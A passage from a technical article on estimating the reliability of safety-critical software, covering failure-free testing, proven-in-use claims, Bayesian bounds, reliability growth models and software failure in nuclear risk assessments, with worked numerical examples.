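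They did not think the aviation target absurd, because even at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. A manufacturer might well meet the target, but would find out only after the fleet had flown for a very long time. One solution is to design the plant or aircraft so that it doesn't need such reliable software. They cited British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming a pfd below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, a level that 46,050 tests can support.

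### How the estimate can go wrong

All these numbers depend on the tests resembling real use. If the team draws its demands from summer records, the tests will never reveal the sign error that matters in freezing weather. The program could pass all 4,603 tests and still, because of that error alone, fail on 4% of demands at plant B, which is 40 times the claimed limit.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the record, not just a similar one. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records omit that combination because it has nothing to do with normal operation. If it occurs occasionally in the new application, the software stops performing its function each time.

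The arithmetic does not require the test demands and the real ones to be identical. If the tests miss a kind of demand that makes up a fraction ε of the real ones, the true pfd can exceed the tested one by at most ε. But for a claim of 10⁻³, one unforeseen demand in 1,000 doubles the upper limit on the pfd to 2 × 10⁻³, and the team may not know what all the inputs are. In another of their cases, developers assured the assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

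The team also has to recognise every wrong response. If its checker misses half of them at random, twice as many tests make up for that. But if whoever wrote the checker used the same wrong pressure limit as the programmer, the checker will accept every failure that limit causes, and running more tests will not reveal them.

Tests that depend on each other, such as successive readings of the same pressure, provide less information than the same number of independent tests. Data left in memory from earlier runs can also make tests dependent. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, Linux deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers, so even a restart doesn't return it to a fixed state. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that in the worst case, ignoring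 even slight correlations between failures can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic.

Finally, the estimate applies to only one version of the program. In 1997 Littlewood and David Wright showed that, after a team fixes a fault found in testing, it is more cautious to keep counting the failure and assume that the fix achieved nothing than to restart the count and ignore the earlier tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reproduces their numbers for a team that starts with the uniform belief and wants a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 demands. The team needs 4,602 tests if none fails, 9,229 if one fails and 13,855 if two fail. This method may not be cautious enough if the fix introduces a worse fault.

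### Proven in use

A company that wants to reuse an existing program may offer the program's operating record in place of tests. This is called a "proven in use" claim, and Annex D of IEC 61508-7 contains the standard's guidance on the statistics. The 2010 edition recommends the approach particularly for operating systems, library modules and compilers. Ladkin (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, singled out that recommendation as a sign that the annex needed revising.

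Ladkin and Littlewood illustrate the problem with the example of a client who wants to use a real-time operating system, which runs other programs to strict deadlines, in a SIL 3 function. The client has logs of about 10⁸ failure-free hours. The target failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and 4.6 × 10⁷ failure-free hours would be enough to support it at 99% confidence. The client has more than twice that many.

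They reject the claim. An operating system retains state from startup to shutdown, so the whole sequence of inputs in between, including its timing, counts as a single input. Such a sequence hardly ever occurs twice. They conclude that the claim would hold only if the new application produced exactly the sequences in the logs, and they see no way to show that it would.

The new inputs don't have to repeat the old ones, just as a pollster needs to sample from the people who will vote but doesn't need to meet the same voters again on election day. But the client needs evidence that the old and new inputs come from the same random process. That evidence is very hard to get for an operating system, because a new application will call different functions in a different order. The operating record may also cover many versions of the software. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Paper on Software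 Reliability and the Urn Model* wanted Annex D to warn in big red letters that the method doesn't work in such cases.

Statistical estimation is more promising for a protection system that acts on separate demands. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that statistical methods have been used successfully to assess such software for British nuclear plants. If one plant has logged every demand and checked every response, another plant with the same vessel, climate and program version could reasonably use that record to support a claim about its own system's failure probability.

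The IEC has revised Annex D for the third edition of Part 7, with new wording, explanations and examples on "proven in use". Voting on the text closes on 13 November 2026.

### Test results and the SIL table

The low-demand column of the SIL table gives limits on PFDavg. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that PFDavg differs from pfd because PFDavg measures unavailability. If so, a team that has shown a pfd below 10⁻³ cannot simply look up that figure in the table.

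Suppose a program gives a wrong response to one demand in 1,000 and then needs a minute to restart. If it receives one demand every ten years, it is unavailable for one minute in 10,000 years, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the time. If it receives one demand an hour, it is unavailable for 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ of the time. Its pfd is 10⁻³ in both cases. An engineer who looked up the unavailability in the table instead of the pfd would give far too good a grade to a program that leaves the valve open once in 1,000 demands.

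The owner can use the test result by adding it to the hardware figure. The chance that the valve stays open on a demand is then at most about 3.7 × 10⁻³ + 10⁻³ = 4.7 × 10⁻³, which is within the limit of 5 × 10⁻³. This sum is not a PFDavg, and IEC 61508 doesn't require it. The developers still have to follow the techniques for SIL 2. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated that software meets its share of a reliability target, and they think such demonstrations should be routine.

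### Claims from partial beliefs

Bayesian methods allow a stronger claim if the assessor has good reasons to trust the program before testing. But few assessors can honestly state a probability for every possible pfd. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a 90% chance that the program has no faults. The method then finds the least favorable result that any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs could produce.

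This can require many more tests when the stated beliefs are weak. Salako and Muhammad took the uniform belief and kept only the probabilities of a pfd below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The number of failure-free tests needed for the 46-demand claim rose from 4,602 to 46,861. In the worst case, nearly all of the initial probability is at a pfd of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. A program with that pfd would often pass thousands of tests and could still fail later. The uniform belief makes pfds in that region very unlikely without justification.

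The method gives stronger claims when the assessor can justify some probability q that the program has no faults at all. Let x be the pfd if it does have faults. After k demands without a failure, the probability of getting through the next m is

[q + (1 − q)(1 − x)^(k+m)] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − x)^k].

The assessor doesn't know x, so the method uses the value that makes this probability smallest. A large x would have shown itself in the tests, and a tiny one would do little harm later. For q = 90% and k = m = 4,603, the worst value is x = 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. The table gives the guaranteed probability that a program will handle as many demands again as it already has:

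| Initial probability of no faults | Guaranteed probability of an equally long run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 97% |

With no prior opinion, the probability was 50%. The improvement comes almost entirely from q, so the claim depends on the evidence for q. A single failure can also invalidate the claim, because it proves that the program has a fault. If the assessor has stated no other beliefs, the worst case is then a pfd close to 1, and the guaranteed probability drops to zero however many demands the program has handled correctly.

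### A channel that may be perfect

A plant can also add a second channel, but two channels that each have a pfd of 10⁻³ do not give a combined pfd of 10⁻⁶, because they tend to fail on the same difficult demands. Testing can't justify multiplying the two figures. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If they fail independently, a voting system built from them fails at about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If they actually fail together at 10⁻⁵ per hour, a year of testing will most likely reveal no joint failures, and the system's true failure rate will be over 300 times the claimed rate.

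In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case where multiplying probabilities works. Their model grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code and had to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻³. The backup is hardwired and so simple that an assessor might believe it has no design faults.

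Let pA be the pfd of the complex channel A, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that it could ever fail through a design fault. Both channels can fail together only if B is imperfect, so

P(both fail) = pB × P(both fail, given that B is imperfect) ≤ pB × P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) = pB × pA.

The inequality covers the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The last step holds because whether B has a fault is settled before any demand arrives, and knowing the answer gives no information about whether A will fail on the next demand.

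Suppose the vessel has a small separate unit added that only closes the valve at 10 bar. If pA is 10⁻³ and the new unit has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a design fault, the probability that both fail is at most 5 × 10⁻⁵. Showing this by testing alone would take about 92,000 tests. The unit would make the vessel only slightly safer, because the valve already contributes 3.5 × 10⁻³ to the probability of failure, but it could make a reactor with better hardware much safer.

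The proof assumes that pA and pB are known, but in practice assessors have only beliefs about them. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the engineers understood the hazard properly. If they did, pA = 0.0005 and pB = 0.01. If they misunderstood it, pA = 0.01 and pB = 0.8. The averages are close to 10⁻³ and 0.05, as before, but the average of the product is 4 × 10⁻⁴, about eight times the earlier bound. Littlewood and Rushby recognise that beliefs about pA and pB can be dependent in this way. They show that, under assumptions they consider quite plausible, an assessor can allow for the dependence by estimating three parameters.

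The channels must also be separate from the sensors onward. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor method of filtering spikes from sensor data in software that had no diverse backup. A second channel that received the same filtered data would not have helped. A second channel can also shut the plant down when nothing is wrong, and this risk requires a separate analysis.

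pB is the hardest number to support. Under the rule for past projects, an assessor with no prior opinion would need 18 perfect programs out of 18 similar ones to justify a pB of 1 in 20, and nobody can be sure that any of the 18 was perfect. A formal proof that the program meets its specification is better evidence, but it doesn't cover mistakes in the specification. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose pfd may be above zero if it is small enough to make no practical difference. It is easier to believe that a real device is quasi-perfect, but the assessor still has to justify a probability that ordinary testing can't confirm.

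## Forecasting reliability from the faults already found

An estimate from failure-free tests applies to one version of a program, but a program in development changes with each fault fixed. Software reliability growth models are meant for this period. Testers record when each failure happens and developers fix the fault behind it, so the gaps between failures should get longer. An analyst fits a curve to the failure times and extends it to forecast the next failure or the failure rate at a later date. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) classes the best-known models as black-box models because they leave out the program's internal structure.

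### Four models

In the model that Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972, a program starts with N faults that all cause failures at the same rate φ. Every fix works perfectly. After i − 1 fixes, the failure rate is

λᵢ = (N − i + 1)φ,

so each fix lowers it by the same amount.

Littlewood and Verrall (1973) treated the effect of a fix as uncertain. In their model, the failure rate after each fix is a random draw from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. The probability of running for t hours before the i-th failure is

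[ψ(i)/(ψ(i) + t)]^α, with ψ(i) = β₁ + β₂i.

If β₂ is positive, the failure rate tends to fall as i increases, but any single fix can make the program worse. The model has no parameter for the total number of faults.

Goel and Okumoto (1979) modelled the expected number of failures by time t:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

Here a is the expected total number of faults and b is the rate at which each one causes a failure. The failure rate is the slope of the curve, abe^(−bt). Abdel-Ghaly (1986) explains in *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models* that this is the Jelinski-Moranda model when the total number of faults, N, follows a Poisson distribution with mean a.

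Musa and Okumoto (1984) used a curve with no upper limit:

m(t) = α ln(βt + 1).

Its slope, the failure rate, is αβ/(βt + 1), or αβe^(−m/α). The rate therefore falls by a fixed percentage with each expected failure, so the early fixes reduce it most. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) explains that models of this type assume a program can never be free of faults, because fixes introduce new ones.

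The choice between two of these curves can make almost no difference during testing and an enormous difference afterwards. Suppose a team has tested a program for 100 hours, and two curves both start at one failure per hour:

| | Goel-Okumoto (a = 100, b = 0.01) | Musa-Okumoto (α = 73.7, β = 0.01356) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures by 50 hours | 39 | 38 |
| Expected failures by 100 hours | 63 | 63 |
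| Failure rate at 100 hours | 0.37 per hour | 0.42 per hour |
| Failure rate at 1,000 hours | 0.000045 per hour | 0.069 per hour |

The team's record could not show which curve is right, yet their forecasts for 1,000 hours differ by a factor of about 1,500.

### Fitting a model to five failures

Suppose the program for the vessel's shutdown fails five times in 120 hours of simulated operation. The gaps between failures are 19, 12, 26, 25 and 38 hours, and developers fix each fault at once. An analyst can fit the Jelinski-Moranda model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the N and φ that make this record most probable:

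1. The analyst checks that the gaps tend to lengthen. If a straight line through them does not slope upward, the best estimate of N is infinite.
2. The analyst multiplies each gap by the number of fixes before it and adds the results: 0 × 19 + 1 × 12 + 2 × 26 + 3 × 25 + 4 × 38 = 291.
3. For any N, the best value of φ is the number of failures divided by (N × total time − 291), or 5/(120N − 291).
4. The best N is the one for which 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + 1/(N − 2) + 1/(N − 3) + 1/(N − 4) equals 120φ. For N = 6 the two sides are 1.450 and 1.399, for N = 7 they are both 1.093, and for N = 8 they are 0.885 and 0.897. So N is 7.
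5. This gives φ = 5/549 = 0.0091 per hour. Two faults remain, so the failure rate is 0.018 per hour.

The forecast is an average wait of 55 hours for the next failure, with an even chance that it comes within 38 hours.

The estimate of N is very unstable. If the last gap had been 20 hours instead of 38, the analyst would have estimated about 16 faults instead of 7. If it had been 12 hours, there would have been no finite estimate, and the fitted model would have implied that the fixes had not improved reliability.

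### Scoring past forecasts

John Musa published failure records from several software projects, and one of these, System 1, became a common test case. It failed 136 times in 24.6 hours of running time. Abdel-Ghaly refitted the Jelinski-Moranda model as the failures came in. After 40 failures, its estimate was 55 faults in total, but 96 more failures followed. After 100 failures, the estimate was 106 faults, which gives an even chance of another failure within about 29 minutes. The next four failures all came within five minutes.

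One bad forecast proves little, since failures can come in bursts. Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, therefore presented ways to score a whole series of forecasts. They wanted to help users find out which model, if any, was working on their own data, rather than name the best model in general.

One of these tools is the u-plot. Before each failure, the fitted model gives the probability that the failure will come within any given time. When the failure comes, the analyst looks up u, the probability the model gave to a wait that short or shorter. After the 100th failure of System 1, the next came in only 30 seconds, so u was about 0.01. If the forecasts are good, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth below 0.1 and half below 0.5. Too many small values mean that failures are coming earlier than forecast,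 so the model is too optimistic. The u-plot shows the share of values below each level, and its largest distance from the diagonal measures the bias.

Abdel-Ghaly's results for two records show how the same model can go wrong in different ways:

| Model | System 1, 136 failures | System B10, 86 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda | 0.190, too optimistic | 0.121, no clear bias |
| Goel-Okumoto | 0.153, too optimistic | 0.271, too pessimistic |
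| Littlewood-Verrall | 0.144, too pessimistic | 0.168, probably too pessimistic |
| Littlewood (1981) | 0.081, no clear bias | 0.130, no clear bias |

The last model resembles Jelinski-Moranda but gives each fault its own failure rate.

A good u-plot is not enough to show that a model predicts well, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The statistician Douglas Miller demonstrated this with a deliberately crude forecast that used the average of the last two gaps between failures as the expected length of the next one. On System 1 its u-plot distance was 0.078, better than that of any model in the table, although Abdel-Ghaly calls its predictions "clearly worthless".

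The prequential likelihood detects such forecasts. To calculate it, the analyst takes the probability density each forecast gave to the waiting time that followed, and multiplies these densities together. A model scores badly if its forecasts are biased or fluctuate more than the failures justify. By the 135th failure, the prequential likelihood of the Littlewood-Verrall model was 4 × 10¹¹ times that of Miller's crude forecast.

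The best-predicting model can also change during a project, so a model chosen partway through may turn out to be the wrong one. At the 95th failure of System 1, the prequential likelihood favored Jelinski-Moranda over Littlewood-Verrall by 6.5 to 1. By the 135th, it favored Littlewood-Verrall by more than 800 to 1.

Abdel-Ghaly tried ten models on 18 records of this kind and found that no model was best for all of them. Jelinski-Moranda and its close relatives, including Goel-Okumoto, did badly on most of the records. He blamed their assumption that all faults have the same failure rate, which also conflicts with Adams's finding that rates differ enormously.

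### Correcting a biased model

If a model's errors are consistent, an analyst can measure them and correct the next forecast. Keiller and Littlewood proposed this method, later known as recalibration, in 1984. Suppose 40% of past failures occurred within the time in which the model gave them a 20% chance of occurring. The analyst replaces 20% with 40% in the next forecast and uses the u-plot to adjust the other probabilities in the same way.

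Correcting a model's forecasts for their past bias works only while the bias stays the same. On the System 1 failure record, the Jelinski-Moranda forecasts were reasonable until about the 90th failure and then became far too optimistic, so a correction based on the early forecasts would have come too late. Abdel-Ghaly thought Littlewood-Verrall was a better candidate for correction because its bias on that record was fairly steady.

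### Neural networks

Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) complains that every 1970s paper on the subject introduced its own model and tested the fit on little data. Later comparisons are broader. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) compares the forecasts of several older models, including Littlewood-Verrall and Musa-Okumoto, on several data sets.

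Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025) ran a much larger test in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, using the first half of each of 60 records from commercial and open-source software to forecast the second. They generated artificial failure curves from Goel-Okumoto and three similar models, added a little random noise, and grouped the curves by shape. For each record, they trained a neural network on the curves that resembled the target project, teaching it to predict the next point on a curve from the previous eight.

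For comparison, six traditional models were fitted to the first half of each record, and the one with the closest fit was chosen. The network's forecasts were better on 38 records, worse on 21 and about equal on one. Its median percentage error was 11.9%, against 15.5% for the traditional models. The network also did better than a similar one trained on real projects, probably in part because there are few real records and many are old.

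The improvement is real but modest, and the error measure can make a poor forecast look accurate. The percentages refer to the cumulative number of failures, most of which may already have happened by halfway through the record. If a project had 90 failures in the first half and ten in the second, a forecast of no more failures would be wrong by at most 10%. The network also learned only from curves that level off at a fixed total, with fixes that never add faults. It may choose among such curves better than an analyst does, but it provides no new information about the rare faults that matter for safety.

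### Why growth models cannot reach safety targets

The last ten failures of System 1 were 42 minutes apart on average. A continuous function at SIL 1, the lowest level, may have at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If a program's faults are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude of failure rate, the average time between failures grows roughly in proportion to running time. System 1 would then need about 3.5 million hours of running time, or 400 years, to meet the SIL 1 limit if every failure were dangerous. Not all of them would be, but even if only one in 100 were, it would need four years.

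A program that is good enough for a safety function fails so rarely that the analyst has almost no failure data to fit a growth model to. The vessel's program has to pass 4,603 tests without a failure. That run is much better evidence of its reliability than a growth model, which can only extrapolate from failures before the run, when the program was worse.

Fixes that fail or add faults are another difficulty. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), a comparison of forecasting methods for outages of machine-learning services, gives a version of the Goel-Okumoto approach that allows for them. The failure rate after i − 1 fixes is

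[K − p(i − 1)]λ,

where K is the initial number of faults, λ is the failure rate of each and p is the probability that a fix works. (The paper calls p the probability of imperfect debugging, but the formula makes sense only the other way round.) In the vessel example, with seven faults and p = 0.9, the rate after five fixes is 25% higher than with perfect fixes. This covers the average effect of bad fixes, but not a single fix that introduces a much worse fault.

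Testers can also exercise a program differently from its users. Shape of Code points out that managers want testers to find as many faults as possible, and may care less about imitating customers. Testers who concentrate on difficult cases will find faults faster than users would, while testers who miss part of the operational profile will make the program look more reliable than it is. The latter may have happened with Tropico-R, a telephone exchange whose average time between failures looked unrealistically long during validation testing and fell once it went into service.

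### A bound from the number of faults

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield ask how bad the remaining faults can be after a program has run for t hours, assuming developers fix every fault as soon as it causes a failure. They do not extrapolate from failure times.

A fault with failure rate λ survives t hours undiscovered with probability e^(−λt). On average, it therefore contributes λe^(−λt) to the failure rate after that time. After 10,000 hours, the contributions are:

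| Failure rate of the fault (per hour) | Average contribution after 10,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

Somebody has almost certainly found and fixed a fault with a high rate, and a fault with a low rate does little harm. The worst case is λ = 1/t, which contributes 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. With N faults, the expected failure rate is therefore at most

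N/(et).

The number of faults is a poor guide to the failure rate, but together with the running time it sets an upper limit on the expected rate. For ten faults and 10,000 hours, that limit is 10/(2.718 × 10,000) = 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour.

That limit is an average over all possible outcomes, so it is weaker than an upper bound with 95% confidence. For example, a single fault with a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour has a 63% chance of being gone after 10,000 hours. There is a 37% chance that it remains at its full rate, which is 2.7 times the limit for one fault.

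The derivation also assumes that use doesn't change and that fixes are perfect, though Bishop and Bloomfield argue that violations matter less in the long run. If a fix introduces a new fault, operating time for that fault is counted from the fix. If developers need d failures to diagnose each fault, the limit is d times higher. Operating time is also counted separately for a new type of use, so years of running at the mild plant A would give no evidence about a fault that only freezing weather triggers.

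The bound has been compared with several records. In one experiment with 31 known faults and random test inputs, most times to failure were longer than the bound required, and the worst exception came from a faulty fix. For System 1, assuming 200 faults, about 1.5 times the number already found, the bound gives an average time between failures of at least 20 minutes after 24.6 hours. The actual figure was about 42 minutes. These checks are encouraging, but they used fault counts from after the testing. A team making a real forecast would have to estimate the number of faults, N, beforehand, perhaps from the length of the program. If N is twice the estimate, the limit on the failure rate also doubles.

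The bound can be too pessimistic because it assumes that every fault has the most harmful failure rate for that moment. If the faults' failure rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times too high. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* gives a tighter bound by using a more realistic spread of failure rates.

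Even so, low failure rates take a long time to reach. With ten faults, getting below 10⁻⁵ failures per hour takes 368,000 hours, or 42 years. A manufacturer with 100 units in similar service could accumulate those hours in five months, if customers report every failure and every unit gets each fix. Getting below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the least strict limit for SIL 4, would take those 100 units 420 years.

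The same argument works for separate demands, with t as the number of demands. If the vessel's program starts with ten faults and the team fixes whatever it finds in 4,603 realistic tests, the expected pfd is at most 8 × 10⁻⁴. This is within the 1.3 × 10⁻³ left for software after accounting for the hardware. Unlike the claim from failure-free testing, this bound still holds if a few tests fail, but it depends on the guess of ten initial faults.

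### Release decisions and safety standards

Kim and colleagues say growth models are mainly used to judge whether software is ready for release and to decide where to spend testing effort. With the Goel-Okumoto curve from the earlier table, a manager would expect 37 faults to remain after 100 hours of testing, and another 100 hours to find 23 of them. The manager can weigh the cost of that testing against the cost of fixing those faults after release, and compare the forecast with the next week's results. Forecasts of how long it will take to reach a target are less trustworthy. Abdel-Ghaly warned that a model that predicts the next failure well may not predict that time well.

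Such a forecast has no obvious place in a safety claim under IEC 61508. Forecasting that two faults remain would not change the systematic capability of the vessel's program, which, as Ladkin notes, depends on the techniques its developers used. The failure log could still help an assessor. If the gaps between failures are not getting longer, the fixes are not making the program more reliable, and it is not ready for the final run of failure-free tests.

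## Putting software failure into a nuclear plant's risk model

An engineer can take the vessel's shutdown through IEC 61508 without assigning a failure probability to its program, but an analyst building a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear plant needs such a probability for the plant's safety software. A PRA estimates how often the plant would have an accident, such as damage to the reactor core, by combining the frequencies of mishaps such as pipe breaks with the failure probabilities of the equipment that should respond. If the analyst leaves out the software of the reactor protection system, which shuts down ("trips") the reactor when something goes wrong, the estimate assumes that this software never fails.

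Suppose a reactor needs its protection system once a year, and the hardware fails on 10⁻⁵ of demands. The system has several redundant channels, but they all run the same program, so one fault can stop all of them. The frequency of a demand without a trip then depends on the probability the analyst gives to this software common-cause failure:

| Software probability | Demands without a trip, per year | Share due to software |
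|---|---|---|
| 0 (left out) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 50% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 91% |
| 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 99% |

The result depends mostly on the software failure probability chosen. At 10⁻⁴, software accounts for about 90% of the total, and lowering the value to 10⁻⁵ cuts the total more than fivefold. Perfect hardware would cut the 10⁻⁴ total by only 9%.

### Whether to put a number in at all

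In 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy of encouraging probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in all its regulatory work, as far as methods and data allowed. Two years later a committee of the US National Research Council reported on digital systems in nuclear plants. It acknowledged that software engineers disagreed about whether a program can have an accurate failure probability, but concluded that including software failures in a PRA was better than ignoring them.

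Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) practice changed slowly. Zhu (2005), in *Integrating Software Behavior into Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, wrote that current PRA practice "overwhelmingly neglects" software's contribution to risk. An international working group met on the subject in October 2008, and NRC slides record general agreement that software failures had to be counted and that data were scarce. Opinions on how to model these failures still varied widely.

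The NRC's outside advisers had asked for a "philosophical basis" for software failure probabilities. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) report in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* that Brookhaven National Laboratory then held a workshop of specialists in software reliability and probabilistic risk assessment, and published the results in 2009. The panel called software failure "basically a deterministic process" and justified using probability because people don't fully know the variables behind it. It also agreed that software failure rates are meaningful and that analysts can include them in models of digital systems.

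NRC's *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee* (2015) records a November 2014 meeting at which several members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the advisers who had asked for the philosophical basis, still objected to the definition of a software failure. One complaint was that the definition seemed to ignore the deterministic nature of software. Another was that software can take a wrong action as well as fail to act, much as a human operator can.

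The chairman, John Stetkar, suggested a practical way around this, in which an analyst decides what counts as undesired behavior and how often it occurs, without following the internal state of every component. This is sensible for a PRA because its other numbers also describe what equipment does rather than why.

### Listing the failure modes

The analyst starts by identifying the ways the system can fail. A protection system can fail to trip the reactor when it should, which leaves the plant unprotected. It can also trip the reactor when nothing is wrong, which can start a disturbance that other safety systems have to handle.

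How far to go beyond that depends on the level of detail. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, told the 2014 meeting that high-level failure modes belong to functions, such as injecting water at high pressure, and lower-level ones to particular pieces of equipment. In a report for EPRI, Nguyen lists choosing the right level of detail among the new problems that digital systems bring to PRA. The NRC's staff tentatively concluded that digital systems have failure modes and that software defects cause some of the failures, but that software has no failure modes in isolation.

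Analysts who use different lists of failure modes can't easily compare their results. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Failure Modes Taxonomy for Reliability Assessment of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2015) was an attempt to give them a common list. A task group called DIGREL wrote it to meet the needs of PRA, as a step towards standard methods. A common list doesn't supply probabilities for the failure modes on it.

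### Placing software in the fault tree

A fault tree shows which combinations of failures lead to an unwanted event, here "the reactor does not trip". A combination that is just sufficient to cause the event is called a cutset. If the protection system has four channels and needs two of them to signal a trip, three channels must fail before hardware faults can prevent the trip. A fault in the program that all four channels share is a cutset on its own, which is why it dominates the invented example.

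The analyst must then decide which programs can fail together. Suppose the protection system has two subsystems, one that monitors pressure and one that monitors temperature, and either can trip the reactor. Each has its own application program, but both run on the same operating system. The probability of failure per demand is 10⁻⁴ for each application and 10⁻⁵ for the operating system.

- If the two applications fail independently, the software fails on 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁵ of demands.
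- If the analyst puts them in one common-cause group, so that they always fail together, it fails on 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ of demands.

The choice of groups changes the result elevenfold, even though the programs and probabilities are the same. The experiments with diverse versions suggest that the true value is somewhere in between, since separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

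Dependence can also exist between the cause of an accident and the protection against it. Brookhaven found this at the Advanced Test Reactor at Idaho National Laboratory, where one computer system both controls the water in an experimental loop and trips the reactor if conditions there become dangerous. A failure of the system's processors can start the accident and weaken the response to it. Chu and colleagues therefore had to add processor failures to the causes of the accident in the reactor's existing PRA. Multiplying the accident frequency by an average failure probability for the trip function would have left out this dependence.

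### Estimating the probability from development quality

The remaining step is to assign the probabilities. Brookhaven reviewed and ranked the available methods (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2013). Based on that ranking, it developed two of them, a Bayesian belief network and statistical testing.

A Bayesian belief network is a diagram of quantities that influence one another. Each quantity has a table of probabilities for its possible values, given the values of the quantities that feed into it. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model for Quantifying the Probability*, built one that links the quality of development to the number of remaining defects, and that number to a failure probability. It divides the work into five phases: requirements, design, implementation, testing, and installation. In each phase, the quality of the development work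 affects how many defects the developers introduce, and the quality of the checking affects how many they remove. The program's size and complexity also matter.

Suppose a program enters the design phase with three defects left over from the requirements. The designers add 20, and reviewers find 90% of the total. The next phase starts with 23 × 0.1 = 2.3 defects on average.

Brookhaven got the structure and the tables from experts. In the first two rounds, it questioned general specialists in software quality, and it adjusted the tables with published data and limited development data. In the third round, people who knew the Idaho loop system and a prototype reactor protection system from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute rated how each had been developed.

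This method is meant to turn development rigor into a number, which the tables of techniques in IEC 61508 don't do. But its last step is weak, because the number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails. The advisers at the 2014 meeting were sceptical for the same reason, and worried about biases in the experts' opinions.

Test results can check such a network only roughly. If it predicted a failure probability of 10⁻³ for the Idaho system, 10,000 tests without a failure would be strong evidence against that prediction, because a system with that failure probability would have only about a one in 22,000 chance of passing them all. The same tests couldn't distinguish a prediction of 10⁻⁵ from one of 10⁻⁷, since the system would probably pass them all in either case.

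### Testing a reactor's trip system 10,000 times

Brookhaven and Idaho National Laboratories ran 10,000 tests on the loop system. Their method takes its operational profile from the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), so that the tests simulate the accidents in which the plant would need the software.

1. The team listed the 200 most frequent cutsets that could lead to a demand on the trip function. They covered about 99% of a total of 0.97 demands per year.
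2. It drew 10,000 cutsets at random according to their frequencies.
3. It filled in details that a PRA leaves out. For example, a valve that closes by accident took between 15 and 45 seconds to do so.
4. A simulation of the loop calculated the flow, pressure and temperature in each case, in steps of a tenth of a second.
5. A computer turned the results into electrical signals and fed them to a copy of the loop system that ran the same software configuration as the reactor.
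6. The team checked whether a trip signal came within half a second of the moment when it was due.

The first full run had many results that were hard to explain, so the team improved the calibration, removed some artificial noise and ran all 10,000 cases again. This time 9,939 trips came within the expected window, 45 seemed late and 16 seemed early. After the team corrected for small errors in the signal path, four early trips and no late ones remained. Chu and colleagues blamed the input and output modules and counted no software failures.

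They started from the belief that every failure probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely. With no failures in n tests, the average of the updated belief is 1/(n + 2), so the estimate is

1/10,002 ≈ 10⁻⁴,

with a 90% range from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. That average matches the system's stated reliability goal of 10⁻⁴, but it isn't a demonstration that the system meets the goal. Showing a probability below 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free tests.

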